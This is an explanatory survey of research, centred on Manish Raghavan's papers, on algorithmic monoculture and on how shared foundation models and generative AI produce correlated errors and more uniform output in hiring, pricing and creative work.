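# Manish Raghavan on homogenization and correlated errors from foundation models and generative AI

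## From shared hiring algorithms to shared foundation models, 2021 to 2023

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or nearly identical ones, and polyculture when they rely on different ones. The terms come from farming, where one pathogen can ruin a region that grows a single crop. Computer security researchers adopted the comparison, followed by critics of automated hiring and lending. The worry now extends to foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and many organisations adapt to various tasks. If hundreds of organisations use one such model in their products or decisions, a flaw in it may reach all the people they serve.

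Manish Raghavan is an assistant professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management who studies how computational tools, including hiring algorithms, affect society, according to MIT Sloan's page *Manish Raghavan*. He formalized monoculture with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, his former doctoral advisor at Cornell.

### Two firms and one ranking

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether a shared algorithm can cause harm under normal conditions, when it works as designed and is more accurate than the alternative. The usual concern about monoculture is that a sudden shock will make every copy fail at once.

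In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but that neither can see. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a ranking from a vendor available to both. The vendor's ranking is more accurate on average, but if both firms use it, they get the same list with the same errors. A randomly chosen firm goes first and hires the top candidate on its list, and the other firm then hires the top remaining candidate on its own. Social welfare is the total value of the people hired, so it measures the employers' welfare and leaves out applicants who aren't hired.

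Sharing a ranking matters for the firm that hires second, because it gets the runner-up from one noisy ranking instead of a fresh evaluation of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which can either hire its top two candidates today or hire one today and rank the rest from scratch tomorrow. Under several standard models of error, reranking gives the better second hire. A shared algorithm therefore has to be more accurate than the private rankings by some margin to make up for the lost independence.

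Firms that look after their own interests can adopt the algorithm before it clears that margin. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own choice, and nothing guarantees that it is the best outcome available. A small case (an illustration, not one of theirs) shows the trap. Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. Let rankings follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking falls by a constant factor for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. The factor is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one. The expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over going first and going second, is then:

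| | Rival uses a private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a private ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm gains by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore use it, and each ends up with 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 each would have had if both had used their own evaluators.

The general proof works the same way. Kleinberg and Raghavan raise the algorithm's accuracy from the human level until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between using it too and using a human evaluator. Let U(H) be the expected value of the first hire when the firm making it uses a human evaluator. Let U(AH) and U(HH) be the expected values of the second hire when the second firm uses a human evaluator and the first firm used the algorithm or a separate human evaluator, respectively. At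 the point of indifference, welfare when both firms use the algorithm equals U(H) + U(AH). But a less accurate first firm leaves better candidates behind, so U(AH) is smaller than U(HH), and welfare would have been higher with two human evaluators, at U(H) + U(HH). If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does strictly better by adopting it, but welfare is still lower than with two human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

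The loss depends on the kind of error. With Mallows rankings, it always occurs at some level of accuracy. When noise is added to each candidate's value instead, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the result for three candidates with Gaussian or Laplacian noise. With fifteen candidates and Laplacian noise, a firm can prefer to share its rival's ranking. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing makes no difference. The losses in their examples are modest. Welfare falls by about 4% in one Gaussian case, and in a case with three firms, each firm's utility is .551 instead of .552. The loss disappears when the algorithm is accurate enough, because it then picks nearly the best people even if every firm uses it.

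Economists usually measure such losses by the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable social welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Kleinberg and Raghavan could not use it in general because a candidate in their model may cost a firm more than they produce. Welfare at equilibrium can then be negative while the optimum is positive, which makes the ratio meaningless. They left open the case where every candidate has non-negative value. Robert Kleinberg (not Raghavan's coauthor), Sinanaj and Tardos settled that case in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, and that no smaller bound holds in general.

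Their proof compares the equilibrium with the best possible arrangement. At equilibrium, firms moving earlier may already have taken some of the candidates who would be hired in the best arrangement. If those candidates account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the equilibrium achieves at least that half. If they account for less, the firms could get more than half the optimum by switching, one at a time, to their choices in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching at equilibrium, the firms must already have that much. The proof requires every ranking to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without some such condition, the ratio of the optimal value to the equilibrium value can be arbitrarily large. The result is fairly reassuring for employers, though half the optimum is a loose guarantee.

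### One arbitrary rule for a whole sector

Kleinberg and Raghavan mentioned a separate concern, that a shared algorithm might lock particular applicants out of a market, but their model does not measure it. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman, focuses on this concern. They concede at the start that a single arbitrary rejection does not wrong anyone unless something else is amiss, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about the criteria. In their example, an employer who interviews only people in purple shoelaces acts arbitrarily, in the sense that the rule serves the employer's own aims badly, but applicants have no general right that employers pursue their own aims well.

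Machine learning systems pick up accidental patterns. For example, if the few graduates of some college in a lender's data all happened to default, the model may turn down every later applicant from that college. The applicant can go elsewhere if only one lender uses the model, but if all lenders use it, the applicant faces systemic exclusion, meaning rejection by every decision-maker in the market. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of work or credit on that scale must be justified, that an arbitrary rule cannot justify it, and that even a rule that serves the employers' aims may not.

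They therefore propose reducing the uniformity. Firms could keep several models of about equal accuracy and pick one at random for each decision, so that no single model's quirks block the same person everywhere. They think breaking up a dominant vendor would help but might not be enough, because rival vendors that train on the same few public datasets can make the same mistakes. These proposals assume that monoculture excludes people whom polyculture would let in. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute that assumption in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*.

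### Shared components

Other researchers wrote the papers that extended the argument to foundation models. Raghavan later extended it to generative AI.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than a hundred authors at Stanford. They observed that almost all leading language systems of the time were adapted from a handful of models such as BERT and T5. Improvements and defects in a base model can both spread to everything built on it, and they warned of "single points of failure". However, they used "homogenization" to mean that developers were converging on the same methods and models. Whether the same people would be harmed by every product is a separate question, since adaptation might remove or hide an inherited flaw.

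Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned that question into a hypothesis. They widened monoculture to include systems that merely share components, such as training data or a base model, and predicted that more sharing would bring more outcome homogenization. In outcome homogenization the same people get the same, usually bad, outcome from many deployers more often than independent errors would produce. Their measure is a ratio:

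*observed rate at which every deployer fails a person ÷ product of the deployers' separate failure rates*

The denominator is the joint failure rate expected if the deployers' errors were independent, a baseline that later work questions. If three deployers each fail 10% of people independently, all three will fail 0.1% of people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they make identical errors, all three fail the same 10%, and the ratio is 100. A ratio of 1 means joint failure is no more common than it would be by chance.

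The ratio deliberately separates correlation from accuracy, so that good averages do not hide the few people whom every system fails. If the same three deployers each failed only 1% of people and again made identical errors, the ratio would therefore be 10,000, although a tenth as many people would be failed by all three.

**Shared training data.** Bommasani and colleagues used records of 1,000 German credit contracts, 21,790 American law students and 3.6 million respondents to a US census survey. They trained models to predict two or three outcomes for each person. In the census data, these were employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. In one condition all the models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other each model had its own sample from the same population. They repeated this with four types of model, running 25 trials for each setting and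 sample size.

Sharing the sample generally raised the ratio but barely changed error rates, so a check of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In some runs, however, separate samples gave equal or higher ratios. In the census data, the effect was much larger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed near 1, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it. The experiment also differs from the hiring case because its models make different predictions about a person, whereas rival employers make the same kind of decision.

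A later theoretical paper, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), suggests why shared data can have this effect. If a rare group of qualified people is missing from the common sample, every model trained on that sample may reject them, however accurate the model is overall, because the data contain no evidence about them. Retraining on the same sample with fresh randomness does not help. Cohen and colleagues proved that pushing the chance of joint failure below γ can require multiplying the sample size by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/γ.

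Bommasani and colleagues' results on shared base models were mixed, and in one respect the opposite of what they had predicted. In their vision experiment, models judged from celebrity photographs whether a person wore earrings or a necklace. The researchers trained models from scratch, fine-tuned the foundation model CLIP (which changes all its parameters), or left CLIP unchanged and fitted a simple classifier on top, which is called probing. Training from scratch gave the highest ratio, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. If sharing a base homogenizes outcomes, probing should have given the highest ratio and training from scratch the lowest. They conjecture that CLIP's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs.

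The language experiment adapted one model, RoBERTa, to four text classification datasets. Probing again homogenized more than fine-tuning. A third method, BitFit, leaves 99.92% of the parameters unchanged but homogenized about as much as fine-tuning, which changes all of them, so the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to shared failures. This experiment had no models trained from scratch, and because its datasets had no people in common, it could compare only groups of texts, sorted by gendered words. The two experiments show that the method of adaptation affects homogenization, but not that building on a common foundation model makes joint failure more likely than building separately.

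### Commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, turned to products already on the market. They took an existing audit of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three each for recognising facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of texts. On all eleven test datasets, the three competing systems failed together more often than independence predicts. Applying the 2022 ratio to four of the datasets gives:

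| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

The dataset with the highest ratio also has the fewest cases that all three systems get wrong, so it helps to read the last two columns together.

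Improvements fixed few of the cases that every system got wrong. When a system improved between 2020 and 2022, cases that both its competitors also failed made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. In one year, for example, Amazon's sentiment system fixed 78 such cases on the WAIMAI dataset but began to fail on 78 others that its competitors also got wrong.

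The cause of these joint failures is harder to establish. Toups and colleagues suspected that shared data and base models were responsible, but could not test this because too little is known about how the companies build their products. The systems may also fail together because some cases are hard. In one set of faces, joint failure was more common when human labellers disagreed more, but it also occurred on faces that nearly all of them labelled the same way. Difficulty could explain the whole pattern only if about a quarter of all cases were about three and a half times harder than average.

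They also compared two skin-lesion classifiers with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images. The rate at which both classifiers failed on the same image was 8.2% above what independent errors would produce for the darkest skin and 1.5% below it for the lightest. The doctors showed no such disparity. Overall, however, the doctors' outcomes were more homogeneous than the classifiers', so human judgment, which is usually treated as an example of polyculture, can also produce strongly correlated errors.

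## Competition and the diversity of generative AI output, 2024 to 2026

Generative AI tends to make people's work more alike, even when it improves each piece. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 19 studies that compared people working with AI against people working alone. The AI-assisted work was more similar from person to person by about a third of a standard deviation, a small effect that was strongest when people had to produce ideas within set constraints. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Dehghani analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that polishing texts with language models keeps their core content but makes their style more uniform, reducing the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

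Participants in experiments often gain little by standing out, whereas an advertiser or a job applicant may lose by resembling a rival. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, therefore asked whether homogenization lasts once producers compete. He concludes that competition pushes producers towards diversity, though not as far as would be best for society. He revised the paper in 2025, and *Management Science* published it in October 2026.

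### A game with costly duplicates

In Raghavan's model, several players use the same AI tool to answer the same request. There is a fixed list of possible answers, each with its own value, and the tool ranks them, not always correctly. A player decides how widely to sample, from always taking the tool's top answer to choosing evenly among all of them, but can never make a lower-ranked answer more likely than a higher-ranked one. Each player then draws one answer at random. If C players draw the same answer, worth d, each receives:

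*d ÷ C^γ*

Here γ sets the penalty for duplication. At γ = 0 there is no penalty, at γ = 1 players who give the same answer split its value evenly, and as γ grows without limit the value of a duplicated answer approaches zero.

The ban on reordering reflects how a setting called sampling temperature works. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the top token and raising it spreads probability out, but the tokens stay in the same order from most to least likely. If one token is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 16 times as likely at temperature 0.5 and twice as likely at temperature 2. For answers several tokens long, the order stays only roughly the same.

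Raghavan's simplest example has two players, two answers worth 3 and 2, and γ = 1. A lone player would always give the better answer. If both players do that, they get 1.5 each, and either could do better by sometimes giving the other answer, which nobody is supplying. Let p be the probability that each player gives the better answer. At equilibrium both answers must pay equally well, because otherwise a player would shift towards the one that pays more:

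*3(1 − p) + 1.5p = 2p + 1(1 − p)*

The left side is the average payoff from the better answer, which earns 3 if the rival gives the other one and 1.5 if the rival gives the same one. The right side is the equivalent for the lesser answer. The solution is p = 4/5. Total welfare is the combined value of the distinct answers that the players produce:

| What both players do | Probability of the better answer | Expected total welfare |
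|---|---|---|
| Always give the better answer | 1 | 3 |
| Equilibrium | 4/5 | 3.6 |
| Social optimum | 3/5 | 3.8 |

The equilibrium falls short of the highest possible total because part of what a player earns comes out of the rival's share. At p = 4/5, either answer earns a player 1.8 on average, but the better answer adds only 0.6 to the total because the rival usually gives it too, while the lesser answer adds 1.6. Both players would be better off if both moved to 3/5, but each would then gain by giving the better answer more often.

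Raghavan proved that, in general, adding players or raising γ never makes the equilibrium less diverse and usually makes it more diverse. In the example, a third player lowers p from 0.8 to about 0.68, and with very many players it approaches 3/5. With that many players, the optimum has moved to an even split, because the main risk is that nobody supplies one of the answers. The equilibrium is never more diverse than the optimum. The two coincide when duplicates are worthless, since a player then gains only by giving an answer that nobody else has given. The price of anarchy is 2, the same bound that Robert Kleinberg and colleagues later proved for the hiring model.

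A second tool can add more than wider sampling does. Suppose (an illustration, not one of Raghavan's) that another tool ranks the answer worth 2 first. One player can then always give the first answer while the other always gives the second, for a total of 5, and neither gains by switching. The second tool is worse for a lone user but valuable in a market because it ranks the answers differently. The old equilibrium at 4/5 also remains, so the players may never reach the new one.

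Raghavan showed that a tool every user would choose if they had no competitors can end up with the smaller share of the market when users compete. A tool with a perfect ranking can hold the whole market against any rival, but any other tool would lose part of its market to some possible rival once there are enough users. A developer might therefore do better by filling a gap that existing tools leave than by topping a benchmark.

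### Scattergories and app icons

Raghavan tested these predictions with Scattergories, a game in which players get a letter and a category and score only for valid answers that nobody else gives. He used six small open models from 2024, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 25 letter-category pairs. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the experiment tests the mechanism but doesn't show how current products behave. Up to 15 simulated players chose a temperature, and a seventh model judged whether their answers were valid. In the main runs, players who gave the same answer split its value. Under the game's real rules, the equilibrium and the optimum should coincide, leaving no gap to measure.

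Higher temperatures produced fewer duplicates but more invalid answers. As the theory predicts, the equilibrium temperature rose with the number of players and stayed at or below the socially optimal temperature. In a few cases, however, there was no equilibrium in which all players chose the same temperature.

The ranking of the models also changed with competition. Without rivals and at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi 3.5 68%. With enough rivals, players did better with Phi, and a clear majority chose it when they could pick either. Both models gave more varied answers at high temperatures, but much of Llama's extra variety came from wrong answers. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive post-training, the stage in which developers tune a model on instructions and human preferences, may have improved its first choice but made its other choices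 worse. He did not test this, and he warns against drawing general conclusions about the two models. Llama 3.2 did worse than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition but could still attract a small share of players.

The theory assumes that users cannot change how a tool ranks its answers, but a clever prompt might. To test this, Raghavan ran each model with 33 input variants (11 prompts at three temperatures each), using some prompts to ask for answers that no one else would think of. To compare two variants, he calculated how much probability would have to move for one to rank its answers in the same order as the other. The rankings varied somewhat with the prompt but much more with the model, and a standard clustering algorithm correctly grouped all 198 combinations of model and variant by model. However, the prompts were low-effort variations, and users who supply long examples or personal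 details might change the rankings more.

More deliberate prompting seems to recover some variety. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with unaided people on short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. With neutral prompts, each model's outputs resembled one another more than people's did. Changing the temperature or prompting with a mixture of 32 personality profiles could bring the outputs closer to human diversity. Azad and Baten measured how similar the outputs were, not how the models ranked them, so their result doesn't contradict Raghavan's clustering.

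Raghavan's second experiment had no fixed list of answers. Players chose among four image models, and each player generated an app icon from the same written description. The customer took the image that looked most like the app's real icon, and the player who produced it won the whole sale. Two images are almost never identical, so here a player is hurt by producing an image similar to a rival's. CogView4's images were closest to the real icons on average, but once there were enough players, some chose the other three models. The icons became more varied as players were added, though less varied than at the optimum. Customers lost little, because the icon they took was nearly as close to the real one as at the optimum.

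### Writers with something to gain

The players in these experiments are simulated, and a program computes their best moves. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether people respond to the same pressure. In two randomized trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera, half of them with an AI assistant. Some could earn a bonus for being more original than their peers, and others for meeting a standard of technical quality.

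Among the people who wrote pitches with AI, those rewarded for originality produced more diverse work on six of seven measures of meaning and style. In the smaller story trial, most measures also showed more diversity with the reward, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even with the reward, AI-assisted writing remained less diverse than unaided writing on most of these measures. Work written for the reward was also of somewhat lower technical quality.

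Jo and Raghavan conclude that much of the recovered variety probably came from people's own edits, which the 2024 model leaves out. In the median pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the assistant when writers were rewarded for originality, compared with 87% when they were rewarded for quality. In the story trial, the originality group spent up to 50% more time writing prompts without a matching gain in diversity. This supports the claim that competition makes output more diverse, but gives weaker support to Raghavan's further suggestion that competition will lead developers to build more diverse models, since writers can also respond by using less of what a model gives them.

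The two bonus schemes also differed in how many people could win, since only the top quarter could earn the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. The trials therefore cannot separate the effect of valuing originality from the effect of competing for scarce prizes.

### When similarity costs nothing, or pays

Every player in Raghavan's model answers the same request, so the theory covers rivals for one customer or audience. It explains little about a gradual convergence of style among people who write for different purposes. The theory also applies only when similarity hurts the producer. In his example, teachers who use AI to write homework problems have no reason to avoid each other's problems until someone posts the solutions online. The people who benefit from variety also may not be the ones who bear the burden of producing it. AI developers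 gain from the diversity of the public text they train on, but the people who write that text get no reward for supplying it.

Competition between platforms can even reduce the number of models in use. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, studied platforms that choose which developer's model to offer their users. In one of their examples, two platforms serve two equally large groups:

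| | Score with group A | Score with group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Model 3 (added later) | 0.91 | 0.77 |

When only the first two models are available, each platform adopts a different one. Users choose the platform that suits them better and get 0.85 on average. When the third model becomes available, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny, but the example shows that a good all-round model can remove the niches that would otherwise keep several models in use.

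In pricing, sellers may want to be alike. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025), which Raghavan co-wrote, models two firms that sell the same product. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict whether a customer would pay full price, and offers a discount to those it predicts would not. The algorithms' errors may be independent or correlated.

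Correlated errors hurt customers. Suppose two firms use algorithms that are each right 80% of the time. A customer who would have paid full price gets a mistaken discount from at least one firm 36% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 20% of the time if the algorithms are identical. A customer who can afford only the discounted price gets a discount from at least one firm 96% of the time if the errors are independent and 80% of the time if the algorithms are identical. Jo and colleagues proved that consumer welfare always falls as correlation rises, provided that both firms still do best by following their algorithms.

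For the firms, correlation has a benefit and a cost. It replaces cases in which only one firm offers a discount with cases in which both do or neither does, in equal numbers. With customers who would pay full price, this raises the firms' combined profit, because a firm that charges full price is less likely to lose the sale to a cheaper rival. With customers who need the discount, it lowers profit, because sometimes neither firm offers one and nobody makes a sale. Let θ be the share of customers who would pay full price, and R the profit on a full-price sale divided by the profit on a discounted one. Let σ be the probability that a customer who would pay full price does so even though the other firm is offering a discount, perhaps because they didn't compare. Firms gain from correlation when:

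*σ < (Rθ − 1) ÷ (2θ(R − 1))*

If three-quarters of customers would pay full price and a full-price sale is three times as profitable as a discounted one, firms gain from correlation unless at least about 42% of these customers would miss the discount. If only 10% would, two identical algorithms that are right 60% of the time earn the firms slightly more than two independent ones that are right 70% of the time. The incentive to use correlated algorithms is strongest where customers are most sensitive to price.

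Jo and colleagues illustrated this with Californian census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for willingness to pay. Each firm could use a random forest, which combines many decision trees, or logistic regression, which is simpler but predicted less accurately. Two logistic regressions trained on separate samples agreed with each other more than two random forests did. Under some combinations of prices and customer behaviour, both firms earned more with the less accurate method, and neither could earn more by switching alone. Because the prices and purchases were simulated, the results are evidence of a possible incentive but don't show what real firms do.

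US law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally lets each firm choose the best pricing tool for its own business, even if its rival chooses the same one. Jo and colleagues argue that deliberately choosing correlated algorithms can amount to illegal collusion. They suggest that courts could treat a firm's choice of a less accurate model as evidence of collusion, since that makes little business sense unless the firm expects its competitor to follow.

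## Measuring correlated errors and the risk of joint failure, 2025 and 2026

A firm that wants to avoid its rivals' mistakes can choose a different model, and a regulator worried about monoculture can encourage firms to use several vendors. Both remedies work only if different models make different mistakes. Models have correlated errors when they fail on the same cases more often than expected under a stated baseline. Recent studies have found strongly correlated errors even between models from different companies, but the size of the correlation depends on the baseline.

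### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

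Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if models pick wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Observed, average over all pairs of models | 42.3% | 60% |
| Share of pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

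Models from the same developer gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added only about 5 points, and sharing a developer or a base architecture added 7 or 8 points each. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

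Correlated errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. A model acting as judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake. On HELM, judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges, especially models from the judge's own developer.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring in which every firm ranks the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms rank at random, an applicant has about a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of getting no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, since every firm would interview the same people. When the firms used an assortment of language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

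But those random rankings ignore merit. Twenty firms that judged applicants perfectly would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. The gap between 20% and 0.3% therefore reflects both shared mistakes and accurate agreement about weak applicants. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be reasonable if some résumés are poor fits.

The results also change when each firm can hire only one person and each applicant can take only one job. In a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when every firm used the same model, because a candidate one firm wanted had offers from many and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely under random rankings.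 Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random assortment of models but also more correlated.

### Choosing a null model

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure treats all questions alike, although some are harder than others. Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg (one of Kim's coauthors) and Raghavan took up this problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). They argue that every measure of excess agreement depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst has to choose which models and questions to study, as well as a null model, which is the statistical baseline for how much agreement to expect if models were independent.

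Suppose (this illustration is not one of theirs) that two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and both are wrong on 8%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 20% of 20%, or 4%. They seem to fail together twice as often as they should, and the homogenization ratio from 2022 would be 2. Now suppose that half the questions are easy and neither model misses any of them, while the other half are hard and each model misses 40% of them. If the models' errors on the hard questions were independent, both would be wrong on 40% of 40%, or 16%, of those questions, which is 8% of the whole set. The difference in difficulty therefore explains all of the apparent excess in joint failures.

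Jo and colleagues made this adjustment on real data, using 72 models on HELM and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They borrowed item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly as:

*Φ(aθ + d)*

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The cumulative normal distribution function, Φ, turns the result into the probability of a correct answer. The researchers estimated θ, d and a from the data, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and checked whether these differences were correlated between pairs of models.

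When the null model assumed that all items were equally difficult, most language models looked strongly correlated, as they did under the baseline that Kim and colleagues used. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The main analysis counted each answer option as a separate item, so the null model could also explain why language models chose the same wrong answer, by treating that option as unusually easy to mistake for the correct one. That is reasonable if anyone would be likely to make the mistake, but less so if language models make it because they learned from the same text.

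A flexible enough null model can fit any data. In the illustration, the questions fall into four types: both models are right on 68%, only the first is wrong on 12%, only the second is wrong on 12%, and both are wrong on 8%. Within each type, both models' results are certain and therefore independent, so a null model with these four types fits perfectly and leaves no correlation. Jo and colleagues proved that such a null model exists for any pattern of right and wrong answers, and that it needs at most 2^*m* types for *m* models.

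They also proved that making a null model more flexible never increases the excess it leaves unexplained. If a series of null models comes arbitrarily close to the data, the average covariance between any two models' remainders falls to zero. The leaderboards showed the same trend as the researchers gave each model more separate abilities, up to 64.

### Choosing the models and questions

Jo and colleagues write that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists". An analyst rarely knows in advance which questions are hard, and has to infer difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects will look hard, and the null model will treat their correlated errors as an effect of difficulty, hiding the correlation it was meant to reveal.

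They demonstrated this with 57 models that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which ought to make similar errors because they learn in similar ways. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the correlations looked like noise. They became visible once the researchers added two logistic regressions, 15 neural networks and finally 25 artificial models whose successes were random. If every forest misjudged a person, that person at first seemed hard to classify, but the other models' correct answers showed that the forests shared a weakness. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM looked uncorrelated when analysed alone, but correlated once the analysis included other developers' models.

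A further theorem links this problem to diversity. Two sets of abilities and difficulties may predict almost the same answers and still imply different amounts of correlation. Let ε be a small difference in their predictions, and let *h* measure how varied the models and questions are along the dimension in which they vary least. The two sets can then differ by at most a constant times:

*ε ÷ √h*

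When the population is varied, *h* is large and few rival explanations fit the data. As *h* approaches zero, the bound becomes so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers decide on theoretical grounds what a null model may explain, compare several reasonable ones, and investigate any disagreement. When they tried a null model that allowed each language model two abilities instead of one, the results differed between the two leaderboards. On HELM, the models still lined up along a single dimension that tracked overall accuracy. Their errors may be independent once question difficulty is accounted for, or the models may be too alike for anyone to tell. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that neither accuracy nor specialization in different subjects explained. The clusters matched the models' origins, including common contributors and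 model families, and the researchers concluded that this leaderboard contains some monoculture. Their method covers answers that are right or wrong, and they don't yet know what a suitable null model for free-form text would be.

### Different vendors, similar failures

Later studies also find similar errors across vendors, though some of their baselines are open to the same objection. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of these older models had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise. Much of that correlation could arise without any shared flaw, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters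 on the prediction site Metaculus and found none, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more correlated than others. Because the models tended to err in the same direction, combining all 15 did not reduce their bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold.

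Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models and found that they resemble one another, but that changing the prompt produces some diversity. Finding models that fail differently is harder. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure*, argue that the number of providers is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. They compared 38 models by running pairs of their answers to open-ended prompts through a file compressor, because two texts with similar structure compress better together than apart. They adjusted for text length and character frequency.

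Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks Tieman and Markou tested. The relationship was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. In majority votes among five models, groups chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Buyers can therefore gain some protection by choosing models that behave differently from one another.

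### When many systems fail together

Systemic risk is the risk of harm to a whole market or society, in this case from many systems failing together. Raghavan's papers on monoculture deal with hiring, pricing and creative work, while other researchers have applied the idea of monoculture to systemic risk.

Joint failure can be just as harmful to the people affected when the difficulty of their cases fully explains it. Suppose ten lenders use ten models, each of which misjudges 20% of applicants. If the errors are independent, six or more lenders will misjudge the same applicant about 0.6% of the time. If half the applicants are easy to assess and half are hard, with error rates of 0% and 40%, this happens 8.3% of the time. There is no excess correlation relative to a null model that includes difficulty, yet applicants are 13 times as likely to be misjudged by most lenders as they would be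 if errors were independent. The explanation matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the cases are hard for any model, changing vendors won't help, and lenders need better information or another way to decide those cases.

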